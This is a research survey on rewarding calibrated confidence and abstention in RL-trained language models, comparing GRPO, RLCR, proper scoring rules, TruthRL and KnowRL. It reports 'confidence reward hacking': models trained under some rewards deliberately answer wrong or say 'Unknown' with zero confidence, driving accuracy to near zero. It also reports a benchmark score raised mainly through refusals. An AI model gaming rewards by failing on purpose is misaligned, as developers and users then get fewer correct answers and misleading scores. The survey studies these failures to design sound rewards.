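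ECE can also fall just because a model that always claims certainty gets more answers right. This seems to have happened when Damani and colleagues trained with the binary reward. Ma and colleagues therefore also report a version of ECE that counts only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy. In their GRPO run with the binary correctness reward, this measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362 on the AIME 2024 problems, even though the model became more accurate.

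### Why a batch score teaches little

Multiplying every reward in a training batch by 1 − ECE, calculated over the whole batch, reflects the fact that calibration is a property of many answers, but it gives individual answers a poor signal. If the original reward is binary correctness, a wrong answer earns 0 whether it stated 99% or 5% confidence, and all right answers in the batch earn the same reward, whether or not their stated confidence was sensible.

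A single answer has only a small effect on the factor, and that effect can be in the wrong direction. In a batch of 64, changing one answer's confidence from 99% to 50% alters the ECE by at most 0.023. If nine answers at 90% confidence are all correct, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10. Adding a tenth answer at 90% that is wrong lowers accuracy to exactly 90%, which closes the gap and raises the reward for every answer in the batch.

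GRPO makes the problem worse because it compares answers only within a group. In the painter example, rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 gave the right answer an advantage of +1.73. Multiplying all four rewards by 0.8 also multiplies their standard deviation by 0.8, so the advantage is still +1.73. If GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the factor changes only the size of the update. Adding a shared bonus instead doesn't help either. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that any reward shared by the whole group cancels out of GRPO's update.

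Their remedy for group-dependent rewards is to calculate the group's average reward with and without each answer, and credit the answer with the difference. They didn't apply this to calibration, and ECE would be an awkward choice for it. In a small group, many bins would contain a single answer, and the gap in such a bin is the absolute difference between confidence and outcome. An honest 70% would again have an expected error of 0.42, compared with 0.30 for claiming certainty. In a very large batch, a model can bring the ECE to zero by stating its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. A proper scoring rule avoids both problems because it scores each answer separately.

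### How GRPO can undo a proper rule

A proper scoring rule can still produce overconfidence if the training algorithm rescales the reward. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of a yes-or-no event and rewarded them with the log score. They first tested a toy model on 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with a fixed chance of "yes". With standard GRPO, the model learned to state 1% for every category with a true chance below one half and 99% for every category above it. When they stopped dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the stated probabilities matched the true ones, and the ECE fell from 0.239 to 0.002.

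A group of two forecasts shows the cause. Suppose the event has a 70% chance, and the model states 70% once and 90% once. Relative to the group mean, the 90% forecast scores 0.13 higher if the event happens and 0.55 lower if it doesn't, for an average of −0.08. Training should therefore make it less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation turns the two values into +1 and −1, and their average becomes 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. The reward now depends only on which forecast scored higher, so it favors overconfidence just as absolute error does. Larger groups show the same effect less strongly. Once most forecasts are above 50%, the log scores differ more when the event doesn't happen, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than the reward for it.

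Bereket and Leskovec found the same pattern with a real language model. They had Qwen3-4B predict whether disturbing one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells, and graded its predictions against real experiments. ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it, while accuracy was 67% and 68%. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trained GLM-4.5-Air to forecast events, compared training with and without the division under both the Brier score and the log score. In each case the division left accuracy about the same but worsened both scores, mainly by harming calibration rather than discrimination.

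In these experiments, all forecasts in a group were scored against the same outcome. When a model rates its own answers, a group can contain both right and wrong ones, so the bias may not take exactly this form. It should still appear whenever the sampled answers agree.

### Rewarding Doubt

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, tested a proper scoring rule in a simple setup. A model answered a trivia question and then rated its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. During training, the answer stayed fixed and the reward applied only to the confidence, so the model couldn't improve its score by changing its answer, as it can when a reward covers both. They trained the model with PPO, which compares each reward with a learned prediction instead of a group average. Bereket and Leskovec found that PPO, too, leads to well-calibrated probabilities.

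The reward was the log score, with confidences limited to between 0.001 and 0.999 to keep penalties finite. Before rescaling, the penalty for a wrong answer is 6.9 at a confidence of 10 and 2.3 at a confidence of 9. For a right answer, choosing 10 over 9 reduces the penalty by only about 0.1. A model should therefore choose 10 only if it is at least 98% sure. A reply in the wrong format received −3, below the rescaled minimum of −1.

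The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained one version on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and another on QAMPARI, where questions have several right answers and the model gives a separate confidence for each answer it lists. They also tested the TriviaQA version on two multiple-choice tests it had not trained on, MedQA (medical questions) and CommonsenseQA.

| Test | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
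|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.346 → 0.023 | 0.586 → 0.859 | 63.1% → 63.1% |
| QAMPARI | 0.532 → 0.082 | 0.605 → 0.695 | 25.5% → 24.8% |
| MedQA | 0.448 → 0.115 | 0.508 → 0.665 | 50.7% → 51.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.282 → 0.293 | 0.543 → 0.639 | 68.6% → 71.6% |

Before training, the model gave most answers a confidence of 8 or more. Afterwards it used a wider range, and its confidence scores on TriviaQA became well calibrated and informative. Another method asked the untrained model each question ten times and measured how far the answers agreed. It had an ECE of 0.113 and an AUROC of 0.821, and used several times as much compute per question. A separate classifier that read the model's internal activations was slightly better calibrated than the trained model, with an ECE of 0.019, but had a lower AUROC (0.817) and transferred less well to the two multiple-choice tests.

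The gains varied between models. On TriviaQA, ECE fell to 0.026 for Llama-3.1-8B but only to 0.148 for Qwen2.5-3B, even though the Qwen model's AUROC reached 0.907. Calibration didn't always carry over to new kinds of questions. On CommonsenseQA, training helped the model separate right from wrong answers, but its stated confidences were still off by an average of 29 points. Bani-Harouni and colleagues rightly note in response to this result that ECE doesn't measure discrimination, but a user who relied on the stated percentages would still be misled.

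The grader may also have affected the numbers. For TriviaQA and QAMPARI, an answer counted as right if its word-overlap F1 with a reference answer was above 0.5, so "Theo van Gogh" would pass for "Vincent van Gogh". The ECE of 0.023 measures how well the model predicted whether its answers would pass this check, and its confidence could be less accurate as a prediction of whether they were true.

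## Rewarding correct answers and calibrated confidence together

Bani-Harouni and colleagues kept the answer fixed while they trained the model to rate its confidence in it. If training also changes the answers, the reward has to include a term for correctness as well as a scoring rule for confidence. Under the Brier score alone, a model that is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence gets an average penalty of 0.21, but it can avoid any penalty by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating 0%.

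Damani and colleagues simply add the two parts together. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses

reward = correctness − (c − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². At 90% confidence that is 0.99 or −0.81, and at 10% it is 0.19 or −0.01.

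### Why the best expected reward is p²

If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected correctness is p, and its expected Brier score is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), as before. Subtracting one from the other gives

expected reward = p − p(1 − p) − (c − p)² = p² − (c − p)²

The last term lowers the expected reward unless c = p, so the model maximizes its reward by stating its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both properties.

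Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability to the painter being born in 1874 and 20% to 1871. Answering "1874, 70% sure" earns an average reward of 0.49, "1871, 20% sure" earns 0.04, and "banana, 0% sure" earns 0. Raising the stated confidence in 1874 to 90% lowers its average reward to 0.45.

RLCR does not discourage guessing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, stated with 10% confidence, receives an average reward of 0.01, while "I don't know" with 0% confidence receives 0. The break-even probability is still zero, as under the binary correctness reward. But the model now reports low confidence in the guess, so a user can ignore answers below a chosen confidence level.

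### What RLCR did in training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a modified version of HotpotQA. Each question normally comes with two relevant paragraphs among several irrelevant ones. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from some questions, making those questions hard or impossible to answer from the text. The model reasoned, answered, wrote a short analysis of its uncertainty and then stated its confidence.

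The table compares RLCR with the binary reward and with an alternative that takes more compute, in which a second model of the same size is trained to predict whether the binary-trained model's answers are right. The last three columns are averages over six sets of questions from outside the training data, including trivia, science and mathematics.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other tasks, accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
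|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Binary reward, second model rates answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one point. But its confidences were only moderately informative. Its Brier score was 0.21, compared with the 0.235 that a model would get if it were right 62.1% of the time and gave every answer a confidence of 62.1%.

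On other tasks, RLCR roughly halved the untrained model's calibration error, but an average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy is still large.

Most of the improvement came from the reward, and only a small part came from asking the model to analyze its uncertainty. When the researchers gave the binary-trained model the same instructions, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its calibration error rose to 0.09 and its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113.

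They also checked whether the model's confidences were consistent with each other. Only one birth year can be right, so a model that sometimes answers "1874, 70% sure" and sometimes "1871, 60% sure" is inconsistent, because its confidences add up to 130%. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's confidences in different answers to the same question added up to about 100%. On unfamiliar tasks the total was often higher, but it exceeded 100% by less than with the binary reward.

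The researchers also used the stated confidences to choose among several sampled answers to each question. Weighting each answer's vote by its confidence gave higher accuracy than an ordinary majority vote or picking the single most confident answer.

### Mathematics and the cost of a warm-up

A second experiment used 15,000 problems from Big-Math, a large mathematics dataset. Averaged over three mathematics tests, RLCR matched the binary reward's accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%) and lowered the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. The second model that rated answers did just as well on calibration and had a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67).

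Damani and colleagues also tried a supervised warm-up to improve the uncertainty analyses. They took the untrained model's solutions to 500 problems, had the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 write an analysis of the uncertainty in each, and trained Qwen to imitate the result before starting RLCR. On mathematics, this raised the AUROC to 0.78 and lowered the calibration error to 0.08, with accuracy at 72.2%.

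On five unfamiliar sets of questions, however, accuracy was 43.8% with the warm-up and 50.9% without it. The untrained model had scored 47.8%, so training with the warm-up left the model less accurate than before. The researchers suspect that imitation made the model lose some of its earlier knowledge. The model trained with the warm-up still had the best calibration on those questions, with an error of 0.18, so a developer who looked only at calibration would have chosen it.

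### When calibration counts for too much

RLCR gives the Brier score a weight of 1. With a weight of k, the expected reward for an honest answer becomes

p − kp(1 − p)

At k = 2, the expected reward is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence still earns 0, so the model earns more on average by answering wrong on purpose whenever it has less than an even chance of being right. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking, and they also use the term for declining to answer if the grader counts that as wrong.

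The log score has the same problem. If a right answer earns 1 + ln c and a wrong one earns ln(1 − c), an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns −0.19 on average. The table shows the expected reward for an honest attempt under four versions. In every column, a deliberately wrong answer with confidence at or near zero earns about 0.

| Chance of being right | Brier, k = 0.5 | RLCR (k = 1) | Brier, k = 2 | Log, weight 1 |
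|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.12 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 40% | 0.28 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With the Brier score, a model gets a higher expected reward by deliberately failing when p is below 1 − 1/k, so raising the weight k from 2 to 3 would move the threshold from 50% to 67%. If k is 1 or less, deliberate failure never increases the expected reward. With the log score at a weight of 1, the threshold is about 65%.

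### Conditions for a non-hackable reward

Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards are safe in general. Let a right answer earn f(c) and a wrong one g(c), with any smooth formulas for f and g. They call the pair non-hackable if it meets three conditions:

- More confidence raises the reward for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong one.
- The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true probability.
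- The expected reward for an honest answer rises with its probability of being right.

The first condition turns out to follow from the second, so a designer has two things to check.

The second condition ties the slopes of f and g together. The expected reward is pf(c) + (1 − p)g(c), and its slope must be zero at c = p, so

cf′(c) + (1 − c)g′(c) = 0

At 90% confidence, for example, reporting slightly higher confidence must lower the reward for a wrong answer by nine times as much as it raises the reward for a right one.

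If the model is honest, its expected reward is pf(p) + (1 − p)g(p). The slope of this expression is f(p) − g(p), because the terms with f′ and g′ cancel. The third condition therefore requires that a right answer never receive a lower reward than a wrong one with the same stated confidence. Since f rises with confidence and g falls, the gap between them is narrowest at the lowest confidence, so a designer only needs to check the condition there.

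RLCR barely passes the test, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. If the weight k is 2, a right answer at zero confidence earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the reward fails. The log score fails at any positive weight if confidence can approach zero, because the reward for a right answer then falls without limit.

With k = 2, the gap f(c) − g(c) is 4c − 1, which is negative below 25%. A model with a 20% chance of answering a question correctly can therefore raise its expected reward by becoming even slightly less accurate. For example, it could answer properly half of the time, write nonsense the other half and always state 10% confidence, which raises its expected reward from −0.12 to −0.08. Between 25% and 50%, slightly better answers increase the expected reward slightly, but always writing nonsense and stating 0% increases it more.

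The log score can pass the test if confidence has a lower limit and the score's weight is small. Tan and colleagues had models state whole numbers from 0 to 100 and converted them so that the lowest possible confidence was about 0.5%. With this limit, a log score with a weight of about 0.19 passes, but with a weight of 1 the limit would have to be about 27%.

### Deliberate failure in practice

Earlier work had predicted this kind of hacking, but Tan and colleagues showed it happening on ordinary training data. In their main experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on four sets of questions, including DeepMath, which contains difficult mathematics problems, and their own version of HotpotQA-Modified. In their version, easy questions kept both relevant paragraphs, medium ones lost one, and hard ones lost both. The table shows accuracy after training.

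| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary correctness | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 41.9% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and Brier, k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and log, weight 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and log, weight 0.19 | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 42.6% |
| RLCR (k = 1) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 39.8% |

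The models trained on the Brier score alone got almost everything wrong but were almost perfectly calibrated. On Big-Math, such a model was right about once in 10,000 answers, and its calibration error was 0.005. By the end of training, models with hackable rewards sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

With k = 2, accuracy on HotpotQA-Modified fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, compared with the binary reward. The formula predicts this pattern, because the model has least to gain from trying on hard questions. A developer who watches only the overall average may miss the drop on hard questions if accuracy on easy questions is rising at the same time.

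On DeepMath, both hackable rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero at every difficulty level. The log score with the small weight caused no visible damage. The lower limit on confidence cannot fully explain this difference, because the log score with a weight of 1 had the same limit and failed.

Models didn't always exploit a hackable reward. On Big-Math, the model trained with k = 2 had nearly the same accuracy as the one trained with the binary reward, even on hard problems (31.9% against 32.3%). The two were also within a percentage point of each other on the original HotpotQA, where both relevant paragraphs are present.

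One possible explanation is that hacking depends on whether accuracy climbs past the threshold before confidence falls. If it does, giving up no longer earns more reward than trying on most questions. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved about 25% of the Big-Math problems and stated about 95% confidence on average. At that confidence, a right answer earns 2.8 more than a wrong one even with k = 2, so training at first strongly favors right answers. With the binary reward, the model reached about two thirds accuracy on both Big-Math and HotpotQA, but stayed well below half on HotpotQA-Modified. Tan and colleagues leave the exact conditions for hacking to future work, and four sets of questions are too few to establish them.

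They also trained Qwen3-4B on two of these sets and trained Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, on one. They report that the results largely agreed with the theory.

### Leaning toward over- or underconfidence

Many rewards pass the test, but they differ in how they penalize overconfidence and underconfidence. RLCR, like the Brier score alone, penalizes both equally. Other schemes penalize one more than the other, though honesty still earns the highest reward. This difference matters when training doesn't reach the optimum, because a model that is unsure of its chances of being correct will tend toward the error with the smaller penalty.

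Tan and colleagues order several such schemes from overconfident to underconfident. The binary reward is at the overconfident end because it doesn't penalize overconfidence. RLCR is in the middle. The Brier-log hybrid is at the underconfident end and gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. It behaves like half the RLCR reward at low confidence and like the log score near certainty. Two adjustable families, Overconfidence-k and Underconfidence-k, cover the range between these schemes. Both approach RLCR as k shrinks to zero. As k grows, Overconfidence-k approaches the binary reward and Underconfidence-k approaches the hybrid.

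The table shows how much each of two mistakes lowers the expected reward under each scheme when the true chance is 70%. The last column shows how far average confidence exceeded accuracy after training on Big-Math.

| Scheme | Cost of stating 90% | Cost of stating 50% | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary correctness | 0 | 0 | +31.7 points |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 | +3.8 points |
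| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 | +2.4 points |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 | −4.2 points |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 | +0.5 points |

The results follow the predicted trend but not the exact order. The hybrid was predicted to produce the least confident model, but Underconfidence-4 did. The names describe tendencies relative to the other schemes, and most of these models were slightly overconfident on average.

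Errors in opposite directions also cancel out in the averages. On the easy third of Big-Math, the RLCR model's confidence was about 9 points too low, and on the middle third about 3 points too low. Its overall confidence was 2.4 points too high, so its confidence on the hard third must have been about 20 points too high. The model had learned to be more confident on easy problems than on hard ones, but the difference was too small.

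A developer of a medical system might prefer the hybrid because confident mistakes are dangerous there. On DeepMath, however, the model trained with the hybrid solved only 33.1% of the easy problems, compared with 53.1% under the binary reward and 51.1% under RLCR. This low accuracy is surprising because the hybrid passes the test and gives no reward for deliberate failure. But the guarantee covers only which behavior earns the most reward on average, and training may not find that behavior.

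### How the training algorithm changes the result

Accuracy can suffer even under a safe reward, possibly because a right answer sometimes earns little more than a wrong one. Under RLCR, the difference between a right and a wrong answer with the same stated confidence c is 2c, which is 1.8 at 90% confidence, 1 at 50% and only 0.1 at 5%. Under the binary reward it is always 1. Once a model has learned to state low confidence on hard problems, RLCR therefore adds little reward for improving its answers there. Under the hybrid, the difference at 5% is only about 0.05. Random variation between samples can easily hide a difference this small, which may have contributed to the losses on DeepMath.

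A group of entirely wrong answers provides no training signal under the binary reward, but it does under RLCR. Suppose the model gives four wrong birth years for the painter, with 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% confidence. The RLCR rewards are −0.01, −0.09, −0.25 and −0.49, so training favors the least confident response. This helps calibration, but "Unknown, 0% sure" would score best in such a group. If each of eight answers has a 5% chance of being right, about two thirds of groups contain no right answer. Averaged over all groups, a guess stated with an honest 5% confidence still scores higher than giving up, but only by 0.0025.

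GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which Bereket and Leskovec found to favor overconfidence, should also distort RLCR when all the sampled answers agree. The distortion should be weaker in groups with both right and wrong answers, because the difference in correctness accounts for most of the spread. Tan and colleagues left out the division in all their experiments to avoid this bias. This also gave up a benefit of the division, which would have magnified the small reward gap between right and wrong answers at low confidence.

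### Separating the answer from the confidence

A combined reward gives each response a single score for both its answer and its stated confidence. If the model answers "1874, 30% sure" and is right, it earns 0.51, probably more than the other responses in its group. Training then makes both the year and the 30% estimate more likely, even if 30% was far too low. Such errors average out over many questions, but they make learning noisier.

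Ma and colleagues argue for separating the two goals, so that correctness guides the reasoning and calibration guides the stated confidence. If the confidence score has no influence on the answer, the model can't gain by answering wrongly, and the reward for a right answer doesn't shrink as confidence falls. The designer also doesn't have to find a safe weighting of the two goals. However, separation doesn't fix an improper confidence reward, such as the one Ma and colleagues used.

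Damani and colleagues' use of a second model to rate answers is an extreme form of separation, which by design leaves accuracy unchanged. The second model distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than plain RLCR on mathematics but worse on unfamiliar tasks, and the method requires running two large models. The researchers suggest that a single model may transfer better because it can use what it learned while solving the problem to judge its own solution. It also has to keep adjusting its confidence as its accuracy improves during training.

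### RL-ARC and a second confidence

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, keep the combined reward and add a second stated confidence. The model rates its reasoning as well as its answer. Let r be its confidence in the reasoning and c its confidence in the answer. The reward is the RLCR reward minus an extra penalty:

- for a right answer, λ₁(c − r)²
- for a wrong answer, λ₂r²

The two penalties have weights λ₁ and λ₂. The first discourages high confidence in an answer when the model doubts the reasoning behind it, and the second discourages confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. The grader never checks the reasoning, so r is scored only through the answer.

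The combination is not proper. With equal weights λ, a model that is right with probability p earns the most by stating r = pc and

c = p / (1 + λp(1 − p))

which is always below p unless p is 0 or 1. With λ = 1, for example, a model with a 70% chance should state 58% for its answer and 40% for its reasoning. A smaller λ makes the understatement smaller. The reward doesn't encourage deliberate failure, though, because the best expected reward still rises with p.

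The table shows Lee and Lee's results for three models trained on Big-Math. The mathematics figures are averages over six tests, and the others are averages over six unfamiliar sets of reasoning and factual questions.

| Model and reward | Mathematics, accuracy | ECE | Other tasks, accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, binary | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 |
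| Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, binary | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 |
| Llama-8B, binary | 59.5% | 0.35 | 40.5% | 0.53 |
| Llama-8B, RLCR | 52.1% | 0.29 | 42.1% | 0.28 |
| Llama-8B, RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.25 | 43.3% | 0.19 |

RL-ARC had a lower calibration error than RLCR in every comparison, and its accuracy was slightly to clearly higher. The results in the table are also less favorable to RLCR than those of its original experiments. On mathematics, the Llama model, which had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, was more than seven points less accurate with RLCR than with the binary reward. RLCR's incentive to try may be sound in theory but still leave some models with fewer correct answers.

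The reason RL-ARC works is less clear. Lee and Lee trained Qwen2.5-7B with each penalty alone and tested it on the unfamiliar tasks. With only the penalty for right answers, the calibration error was 0.21, about the same as RLCR's 0.20. With only the penalty for wrong answers, it was 0.15, slightly better than with both. Yet a model can avoid the penalty for wrong answers by always stating r = 0, which would leave the plain RLCR reward.

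The benefit may therefore come from the path training takes. Lowering confidence in the reasoning could also lower confidence in the answer, and RLCR models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar tasks, so any reduction would help there. If so, the same training could harm a model that was already well calibrated.

Lee and Lee also report that the reasoning became more reliable, with fewer shallow arguments and confidence that more closely matched the reasoning's correctness. They used a language model to judge the reasoning and acknowledge that such judgments can be wrong. Their experiments covered two kinds of training data and mostly Qwen models.

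## Paying for "I don't know" and penalising wrong answers

RLCR teaches a model to attach low confidence to a guess, but it never makes "I don't know" the better response. An abstention has to score higher than a wrong answer for that to happen. Kalai and colleagues propose a scale with an adjustable threshold t, where a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t).

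If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so t is the break-even probability. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, 75% needs 3, and 90% needs 9. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for 75%, but that is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds.) If a model is 60% sure the painter was born in 1874, answering gains it 0.2 on average at the 50% threshold and loses it 0.6 on average at the 75% threshold.

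Kalai and colleagues designed the scale for tests rather than training, and they want the test instructions to state both the threshold and the penalty. Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer does, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. If the instructions state the threshold, a single model can do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains. In their 2026 article, they call such tests open-rubric evaluations. They suggest converting existing tests to this format, since special tests for hallucination rarely appear on leaderboards.

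### Break-even probabilities of two trained systems

Any reward with fixed amounts for the three outcomes has a break-even probability. If a right answer earns R, an abstention A and a wrong answer W, answering raises the expected reward when

p > (A − W)/(R − W)

Two training methods use fixed rewards. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. *KnowRL* (2025) gives 2, 1 and −1 for the same responses, and adds terms for the response's format and the factual accuracy of the model's reasoning.

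| Reward | Right | Abstain | Wrong | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary correctness | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| TruthRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| KnowRL, correctness term | 2 | 1 | −1 | 67% |
| Kalai and colleagues, t = 0.9 | 1 | 0 | −9 | 90% |

KnowRL's rewards are no more generous toward abstention than the scale of Kalai and colleagues with t at two thirds. Subtracting 1 from each reward gives that scale's values of 1, 0 and −2. GRPO subtracts the group's average anyway, so the two versions train the model identically.

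But GRPO's division by the standard deviation can change the threshold. If only one response in a group attempts an answer and the others abstain, the division gives a right attempt and a wrong attempt advantages of equal size and opposite sign, whatever the penalty. Training then favors the attempt whenever p is above 50%, even if the designer chose a penalty of 9. When several responses attempt an answer, the penalty keeps part of its effect. TruthRL uses the division, but its threshold is already 50%.

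### TruthRL

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested them on four sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. For comparison, they also trained both models with a two-level reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The table shows averages over the four sets.

| Model and setting | Reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
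|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, documents | Untrained | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| | Two levels | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| | Three levels | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Llama, no documents | Untrained | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| | Two levels | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| | Three levels | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen, documents | Untrained | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% |
| | Two levels | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% |
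| | Three levels | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |
| Qwen, no documents | Untrained | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| | Two levels | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| | Three levels | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The two-level reward nearly eliminated abstention. The three-level reward cut wrong answers by more than half in every setting, but accuracy was 6 to 10 points lower than with the two-level reward. The paper's best-known figure, a fall in wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4%, is for Llama with documents on CRAG, one of the four sets. In that setting, right answers also rose, from 48.8% before training to 56.6%.

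The averages suggest that the models abstained mostly on questions they would have got wrong. With documents, the three-level Llama model's abstention rate was 36.7 percentage points higher than the two-level model's and its accuracy was 7.8 points lower, so it lost about one right answer for every five extra abstentions. In the other settings, 12% to 22% of the extra abstentions replaced right answers, far below the 50% above which answering earns more reward on average than abstaining.

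The models did worse on MuSiQue, the hardest of the four sets. In all four settings, the three-level models gave more wrong answers than right ones on it, though sometimes only slightly more, so they would have earned more by always abstaining.

Under this reward, an abstention scores above the group's average when the group contains more wrong answers than right ones. Wei and colleagues found that during training, abstention became more common in groups with no right answer and rarer in groups with at least one.

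Imitation gave less consistent results. In R-Tuning, developers sample many answers to each training question and teach the model to say "I don't know" when all of them are wrong. Wei and colleagues used 256 samples per question. Without documents, the Qwen model trained this way abstained on 79% of the questions and got 9.8% right, while the Llama model with documents abstained on 11%.

### KnowRL and the missing denominator

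*KnowRL* concludes that rewarding factual reasoning helps a model recognize the limits of its knowledge. Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce the training, but their runs collapsed into refusals whenever they used the learning rate in the released code or skipped the supervised stage before reinforcement learning. A run with the supervised stage and a different learning rate avoided the collapse, and by the end the model refused only 0.2% of the training questions. However, its reward settled at −0.64, compared with about −0.1 in the original.

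The break-even probability probably explains the collapse. A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones can only choose between answering everything and refusing everything. If it is right less than two thirds of the time, refusing everything earns more.

KnowRL's published score on SimpleQA rises from 1.9% to 4.6%. Amatya and colleagues tested the released model and measured a rise from 2.0% to 5.7%, but found that it abstained on most of the questions. The score is the share of attempted questions answered correctly, so refusals are left out of the calculation. For example, a model that answers 1,000 questions and gets 20 right scores 2.0%. If it refuses 650 of the questions it would have got wrong, it still gets 20 right but scores 20/350, or 5.7%.

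Amatya and colleagues call the increase mechanical, which is slightly too harsh. Refusing questions at random would leave the score at about 2% on average, so a higher score suggests that the model mostly refused questions it would have missed. That is a useful skill, but the model was still wrong on about 94% of the questions it chose to answer. The break-even probability was two thirds, so it should have refused nearly all of those too.

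### Averaging over all thresholds

The scale of Kalai and colleagues only teaches a model whether its chance of being right is above or below t. Averaging the reward over all thresholds turns it into a reward for stated confidence. Suppose the model gives an answer with confidence c, and the threshold t is revealed only afterwards. If c is at least t, the answer counts, and it earns 1 or −t/(1 − t). Otherwise the model gets 0, as if it had abstained. Let w(t) be the weight given to each threshold. The total reward is then

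right answer: f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt

wrong answer: g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt

With w(t) = 2(1 − t), the first integral is 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)² and the second is −c², which are exactly RLCR's rewards. Equal weights, w(t) = 1, give c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, which is the Brier-log hybrid from the previous section. The hybrid penalizes confident mistakes more than RLCR does because it gives more weight to high thresholds, where the penalties are largest.

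The derivation also shows that stating the true probability p earns the highest expected reward, because it leads to the best decision at every threshold. If a model with a 70% chance of being right states 90%, its answer also counts at thresholds between 70% and 90%, where it loses (t − p)/(1 − t) on average. Multiplying this loss by 2(1 − t) and integrating over those thresholds gives 0.2², or 0.04, which equals the expected reward lost for the same mistake under RLCR.

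Tan and colleagues prove that every reward that passes their test for discouraging deliberate failure is a weighted average of this kind, plus a fixed amount for right answers and an equal or smaller amount for wrong answers. Choosing among these rewards therefore means deciding which thresholds matter most.

### ByteDance's two attempts

Wu, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance (2026) tried both the original scale and its average in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on mathematics problems.

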